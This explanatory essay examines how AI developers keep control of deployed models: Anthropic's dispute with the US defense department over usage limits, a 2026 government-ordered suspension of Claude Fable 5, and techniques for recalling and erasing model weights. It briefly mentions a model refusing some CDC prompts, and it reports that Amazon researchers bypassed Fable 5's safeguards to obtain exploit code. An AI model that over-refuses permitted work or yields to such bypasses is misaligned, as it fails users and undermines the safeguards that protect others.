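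OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer" as well. In an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. OpenAI, a rival, had won its deal within hours of his own company's exclusion, which is a reason to discount his verdict somewhat. Lin's order quotes the memo but doesn't describe the layer, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI limits itself to cloud deployment, runs its own safety systems there and has staff with security clearances to monitor them.

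If OpenAI runs the filters in a cloud that its cleared staff can enter, it can see and block more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. The department would then have allowed OpenAI something close to the live control it wrongly thought Anthropic had. If the department or a contractor runs the filters, OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic was, but without the two written prohibitions.

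Michael said the department was also deploying Gemini across classified networks, according to MeriTalk. The air-gapped edition of Google Distributed Cloud runs Gemini and is authorised for Secret and Top Secret work, but it isn't clear whether the department uses that edition or what rules it agreed with Google. If the department does use it, Google won't see the prompts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
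|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Refused | Presumably accepted | Presumably accepted |
| Weapons and surveillance | Two prohibitions in the usage policy | Principles that Altman says the department shares | Unclear |
| View of classified prompts | None | Depends on who runs the safety layer | None if air-gapped |
| Live off switch | None | Depends on who runs the safety layer | None if air-gapped |

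### A veto or a request?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious version of this complaint is that Congress and the courts already decide what the military may do, and that voters can remove a government but not a software company. A supplier's own rules can also leave an officer unsure, at a critical moment, whether a lawful order breaks a contract. Thayer (2026) makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

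Michael's best evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025. He testified that Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering to relax its rules, but a commander facing an incoming missile can't wait for the company to answer the phone. Amodei replied in his February statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit Claude's use case by case.

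The usage policy gave Anthropic very little power to block uses it prohibited. The order describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic couldn't enforce technically and whose breach it couldn't directly see. If an agency had used Claude to search through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak, an official inquiry or a contractor who talked about it.

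The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A contract term restrains people who want to obey it, and a large bureaucracy has many such people, including lawyers who would refuse to approve a breach. The prohibitions could therefore have influenced the department's conduct without giving Anthropic any power over the machines, so the department had reason to dislike them and Anthropic had reason to fight for them. An "all lawful uses" term is no easier to check, because a developer that can't see the prompts can't tell whether a use is lawful.

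The veto argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to label a company a security threat. Amodei had offered to help the department switch, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose its supplier. Lawfare took a similar view soon after the February announcement, accepting that Claude raised some concerns about the supplier's reliability but arguing that the designation went beyond the law. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more sympathetic to the department. The military's contractors also use Claude, and the court accepted that a "clean break" was simpler than examining every contractor's uses of it.

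### What a developer has left

A developer in Anthropic's position can still train the model to refuse some requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are copied to a classified network, but the department tests each version before using it and can reject one that refuses too much.

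Training also works better for some rules than for others. A model can learn to refuse to fire a weapon, but if it is asked to match 10,000 phone numbers to home addresses, it can't tell whether the owners are Americans or whether a judge approved the search.

Contract terms work only if the customer signs them, and a customer with several suppliers can choose one that asks for less. A developer might do better to negotiate for evidence of how its model is used than for prohibitions on its use. It could ask for an inspector general or a cleared outside auditor to review the logs and report any breach to Congress. The developer would see nothing secret, and the government would still make the decisions. Nothing in Lin's account of the negotiations suggests that either side proposed this.

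Any company can object publicly, and both courts treated Anthropic's advocacy as protected speech. But objecting was expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the measures Lin blocked would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation, though the dispute also brought a surge of consumers to Claude. A developer also can't object to what it doesn't know about. Anthropic could argue in public about the wording of a contract, but it could not see what the department was doing with Claude.

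The developer can also decline to supply the next version. The copy already running keeps working, but the customer falls further behind with each release. The majority in Washington counted this pressure as part of the risk. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government might try to compel delivery, though he didn't carry it out, so no court ruled on whether he could. The department had less drastic options in this case. It could turn to OpenAI and Google, and it had reportedly cleared Elon Musk's xAI for classified systems as well. One developer's refusal inconvenienced it for several months. Denying it a capable model would require all of them to refuse, and even then it could install an open-weight model without asking anyone.

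## The Fable 5 suspension and the deletion of weights

Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude on classified networks, but one evening in June 2026 it withdrew its two newest models from every customer after the US government ordered it to restrict them. Some customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the episode shows how a developer can recall a closed model from other companies' platforms. It also shows how much easier it is to stop people from using a model than to get the weights back.

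### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday to suspend access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept running.

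The order began with a finding by researchers at Amazon, one of the companies that host Anthropic's models. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

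In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back to its own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

### How each platform cut off access

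Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces a notice about Amazon Bedrock that AWS posted at 9:26 p.m. Washington time, about four hours after the order arrived. It said that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* confirms that Anthropic can't enter the accounts that run its models on Bedrock, so it probably couldn't have cut off customers there by itself.

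GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, on the same day (GitHub, 2026). GitLab users who picked Fable in the chat tool got an error message. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that error rates stayed high until engineers removed the model from the product. At least one company that resold the model was therefore unprepared when the recall took effect.

Google and Microsoft left less of a record. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) lists Fable 5's launch on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft made other Claude models generally available on Foundry on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry, so it could presumably end access there without Microsoft's help.

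Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes sending it requests that day. GitHub restored it to Copilot the same day. Google Cloud told users that Fable would be "returning soon", and the model came back to Google Cloud and Foundry shortly afterwards.

The suspension was an easy test of recalling a model from its hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the US government and had nothing to gain by keeping a suspended model running. Recalling the model from a host that wanted to keep it would have been much harder, particularly on a service like Bedrock, where the host is also the operator.

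### What happened to the copies?

Anthropic doesn't mention the weights in either of its statements, and AWS's notice covers only access. None of the companies has announced whether the partners deleted their copies of Fable 5, kept them in encrypted form or left them loaded on idle machines.

Fable 5's quick return to Bedrock doesn't show whether its weights were deleted from AWS during the suspension. AWS may have had them in place the whole time, but they could also have been deleted and copied back, since even a model of more than a terabyte takes only a minute or two to copy over a fast link. At least one copy of the underlying model must have survived somewhere, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share it and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations while Fable 5 was still suspended.

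The order could have covered the weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the weights probably counts as a release of controlled technology. Answering a prompt is much less certain to count, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code, and a company had already sued over this by 23 June. The government's legal case was therefore strongest for the weights, although the visible effect of the order was on users.

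Lawfare also called the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but assumed that they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model over the internet. This isn't true of Bedrock, where AWS holds them. AWS revoked access "in all regions", so some copies were probably already outside the United States when the order arrived. A ban on sending a model abroad doesn't obviously require anyone to bring back or erase a copy that is already there. The ban might restrict who can handle that copy, but under a 2016 rule that the Harvard Law Review essay cites, potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. If a technician in a foreign data centre could reach only an encrypted file, that would probably not count as a release.

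### From ending access to proving deletion

A developer that wants its model back can do four things, which people often run together under the word "withdraw".

| Action | Who has to act | What the host may still have |
|---|---|---|
| End access | The operator | The encrypted file, and readable weights in any machine left running |
| Withhold the key | Whoever controls the key broker | The encrypted file, and a running copy until it restarts or its lease ends |
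| Erase a copy | The host, or everyone who holds that copy's key | Any other copy |
| Prove that no copy remains | No technical method can do this | A copy that the developer doesn't know about |

In June, Anthropic ended access. It may also have withheld keys, but it hasn't announced that it did.

For a suspension, withholding a key is better than destroying it, because the developer can release it again when the dispute is over. But whoever controls the broker can change their mind, and a court or a government can order them to release the key. Nobody can obey such an order once every copy of the key is destroyed. A developer that expects the host's government to put pressure on the host might prefer to destroy the key and send a newly encrypted file if the host is ever trustworthy again.

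### Destroying the key instead of the file

Large files are hard to erase reliably. A data centre may keep several copies for speed and others as backups, and a solid-state drive often writes new data to a different location, leaving the old data in place for a while. Cryptographic erasure makes it unnecessary to find all of this data. If the weights were encrypted before they arrived, destroying every copy of a 32-byte key makes all the encrypted files useless at once, including any that the host has hidden.

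The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the current American guidance on erasing data. Its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The level of effort matters for weights because an erasure that stops a curious buyer of second-hand servers might not stop a state that can keep the drives for ten years.

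NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which replaced a 2014 edition, describes a shift from choosing how to wipe a particular device to running a programme for a whole organisation. The new edition also covers how an organisation can establish trust in a vendor's built-in erase function. A developer has to trust the host's staff as well, because they run the erase function and tell the developer that it worked.

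BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says an organisation using cryptographic erasure has to destroy all the related keys. These include wrapping keys, which encrypt other keys, and derivation keys, from which software calculates other keys. The organisation also has to record the device, the encryption settings, how it handled the keys and any errors.

Suppose a developer wants to erase the weights at one of its 300 sites, site 17. The key to those weights may be in five places:

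- the developer's key broker
- last night's backup of the broker
- a hardware security module at the site
- the memory of the confidential virtual machine (CVM) that serves the model
- a sealed message that the host recorded when the broker released the key

The developer can delete the key from the broker and its backup, and somebody has to clear the security module. Shutting down the CVM removes the key from its memory and destroys the CVM's private transport key, which is needed to open the recorded message. If the developer forgets the backup, anyone who restores it can still decrypt the weights.

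This only works if site 17's copy of the weights is encrypted with its own key. If all 300 sites use the same key, the developer can't destroy it without cutting off the other 299. Giving each site a different wrapping key around the same weight key doesn't help, because a copy of the weight key taken from any other site would still open site 17's file. The developer has to encrypt the weights separately for every site, but the extra computing time and storage cost little compared with the servers.

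Cryptographic erasure also requires that no readable weights remain in memory. Memory chips lose their contents within seconds or minutes of losing power, though more slowly when cold, so switching the machine off and waiting is usually enough. But a program that crashed may have written part of its memory to a disk, and the developer needs to know that any such file was encrypted too.

The other condition is that nobody copied the key or the weights earlier. A thief who copied the key in March still has it after the developer destroys its own copies in June. An extra key release in the broker's log may be a sign of theft. If the log lists 14 key releases for site 17 and the site's records list 13 starts, the developer should find out what the extra release was for before relying on the erasure. But a thief who read the key from the memory of a genuine machine would leave no extra entry.

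### Filling a memory to prove that it is empty

A developer might want evidence that the machine no longer contains the weights or the key. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method called a proof of secure erasure, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. They had in mind small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might be infected with malicious software and that their owners wanted to clear before installing a new program.

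The owner, called the verifier, sends the device exactly as much random data as its memory can hold, and the device then has to show that it has all of that data. Any old data the device kept would take up space that the new data needs.

For example, a device might have eight bytes of memory, three of which contain a secret. The verifier sends eight random bytes and, after the last one has arrived, asks for all eight back. A device that follows the protocol overwrites everything, including the secret, and returns the right answer. A device that keeps the secret has room for only five of the new bytes, so it has to guess the other three. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the chance of guessing all three correctly is one in 256 × 256 × 256, or about one in 16.8 million.

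The data has to be random because a device could compress a regular pattern and save space. The device must also receive all the data before it answers, because otherwise it could send each byte straight back without storing it.

Returning everything is slow for a larger memory, so Perito and Tsudik let the device return a short fingerprint of the data instead. The fingerprint depends on a key that the verifier sends last. The device can't start computing the fingerprint until the key arrives, so it has to keep all the earlier data.

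On the server that runs the connected edition of Gemini, the method would have to fill about 1.1 TB of GPU memory, 2 TB of ordinary memory and 92 TB of drives. Sending 95 TB would take a little over two hours at 100 gigabits per second, if the drives could keep up, and nearly nine days over the 1-gigabit internet connection that Google asks for. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) describes a method in which the verifier sends far less data. The device produces the filler itself from a short message, using a calculation designed to need most of its memory.

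Speed is a smaller problem than knowing how much memory there is. A sensor has one or two memory chips of known size, but a server also has memory in its management controller, network cards and firmware chips, and its solid-state drives have unreported spare storage to replace parts that wear out. If the spare storage is 5% of 92 TB, that is 4.6 TB, enough for four copies of the largest model that fits in the server's GPUs. A 32-byte key could be in any of these places.

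The server could also get help during the test from a computer in the next rack, which could store the random data and work out the answers while the weights stayed untouched on the server. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the device was isolated during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with Relaxed Isolation Requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues showed that full isolation isn't necessary if the device's link to its helper is slow enough. The verifier asks short questions and times the answers, so a device that has to consult a helper replies too late. That suits a cheap sensor with a slow radio, but a server with 100-gigabit ports can reach a neighbour in a few millionths of a second, so it would be safer for the verifier to go to the site and unplug the cables.

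Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the memory it filled. If the customer had already copied the weights to another disk, the server would still pass without cheating.

### Swapped, broken, bankrupt and seized

A proof of erasure is most useful when the customer keeps an expensive server and the developer wants the weights erased from it. If the developer or its reseller can take the server away, it doesn't need proof from the customer. Cirrascale offers to replace the server and purge the old one for Gemini appliances that are permanently offline. The purge protects the weights from whoever gets the server next, but not from the customer, who has already had it for months. Cirrascale would also need to account for every drive, because the customer may still have any that failed and were replaced during that time.

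A broken drive often can't carry out an erase command or take part in a proof of erasure. Cryptographic erasure still works if the key was stored elsewhere, because destroying the key then requires nothing from the drive. Many drives encrypt their contents with a key stored inside them, so when such a drive fails, the repairer may receive both the data and the key. The developer should therefore rely on the encryption it applied before delivery.

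A failed GPU no longer holds the weights, but it still has its identity key. If someone repairs it, it can sign genuine attestation reports in somebody else's server. The developer should remove its serial number from the list of accepted GPUs on the day it leaves the site.

A bankrupt host may have no engineers left to delete the weights, even if its contract requires it to erase them within 30 days, and a court-appointed trustee may want to sell the servers. The developer may have a good claim to the weights but not to the disks that store them. American bankruptcy law often prevents a supplier from cancelling a contract merely because the customer has gone bankrupt, so the developer might even need the court's permission to stop renewing the key. The developer would be in a better position if the key's lease had a fixed end date from the start, because the trustee could then sell the machines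 with the encrypted files on them and the buyer couldn't open the files.

A seized site is the worst of these cases because whoever seized it owes the developer nothing. Staff might have a few minutes to act. If they had one switch to clear the hardware security module and another to cut the power, they could destroy both the site's copy of the key and the readable weights. Clearing the module alone would leave the model running. If soldiers reach the room first and keep the power on, the model runs until its lease ends, and their engineers can attack the machine in the meantime. From abroad, the developer can refuse to renew the lease, but it may not learn for weeks that an air-gapped site has been seized.

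The police can also lawfully seize servers as evidence. Erasing them could then be a crime, even if the contract requires it. A developer could reasonably ask the court to let it hold the only decryption key, which would preserve the evidence without leaving readable weights in a police warehouse.

### Certificates and shredders

In an ordinary exit, the host sends a certificate of destruction, a signed statement that it erased or destroyed certain devices. The certificate replaces a vague promise with a specific claim by a named person, which makes a lie riskier for that person and easier to prove in court, but it doesn't change what is on any disk. It should list each device by serial number, with the method and date, so that the developer can compare it with a list made at delivery and ask for an explanation if, for example, the certificates cover only 57 of 60 drives.

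Besides checking the paperwork, an auditor can count the drives in the racks, look for backups that the host forgot, compare the broker's log with the machines that should have received keys, and search network records for very large transfers. These checks are likely to catch stray copies left through carelessness, which is probably their most common cause. They are less likely to catch a host that planned the theft, because that host would have avoided using the network and could have edited its own records.

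Witnessed destruction is the best evidence that a particular drive no longer holds the weights. A person the developer trusts reads the serial number, watches the drive go into the shredder and signs for it. The developer then doesn't have to trust the drive's erase function or know how much spare storage it had. Replacing every drive in a server might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is little compared with the value of a frontier model. But a 1,128 GB model fits on a 2 TB memory card the size of a fingernail, and destroying the server's drives doesn't rule out a hidden copy on such a card.

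A contract can at least give the customer a reason to cooperate. Unless the customer has a right to keep its copy, the developer can set a deletion date, end the key lease that day and reserve the right to inspect. It can also withhold the next model until it has accounted for every drive that held the old one. That won't persuade a customer that is leaving for a rival, so the developer may want a deposit that it returns only once it has accounted for them all.
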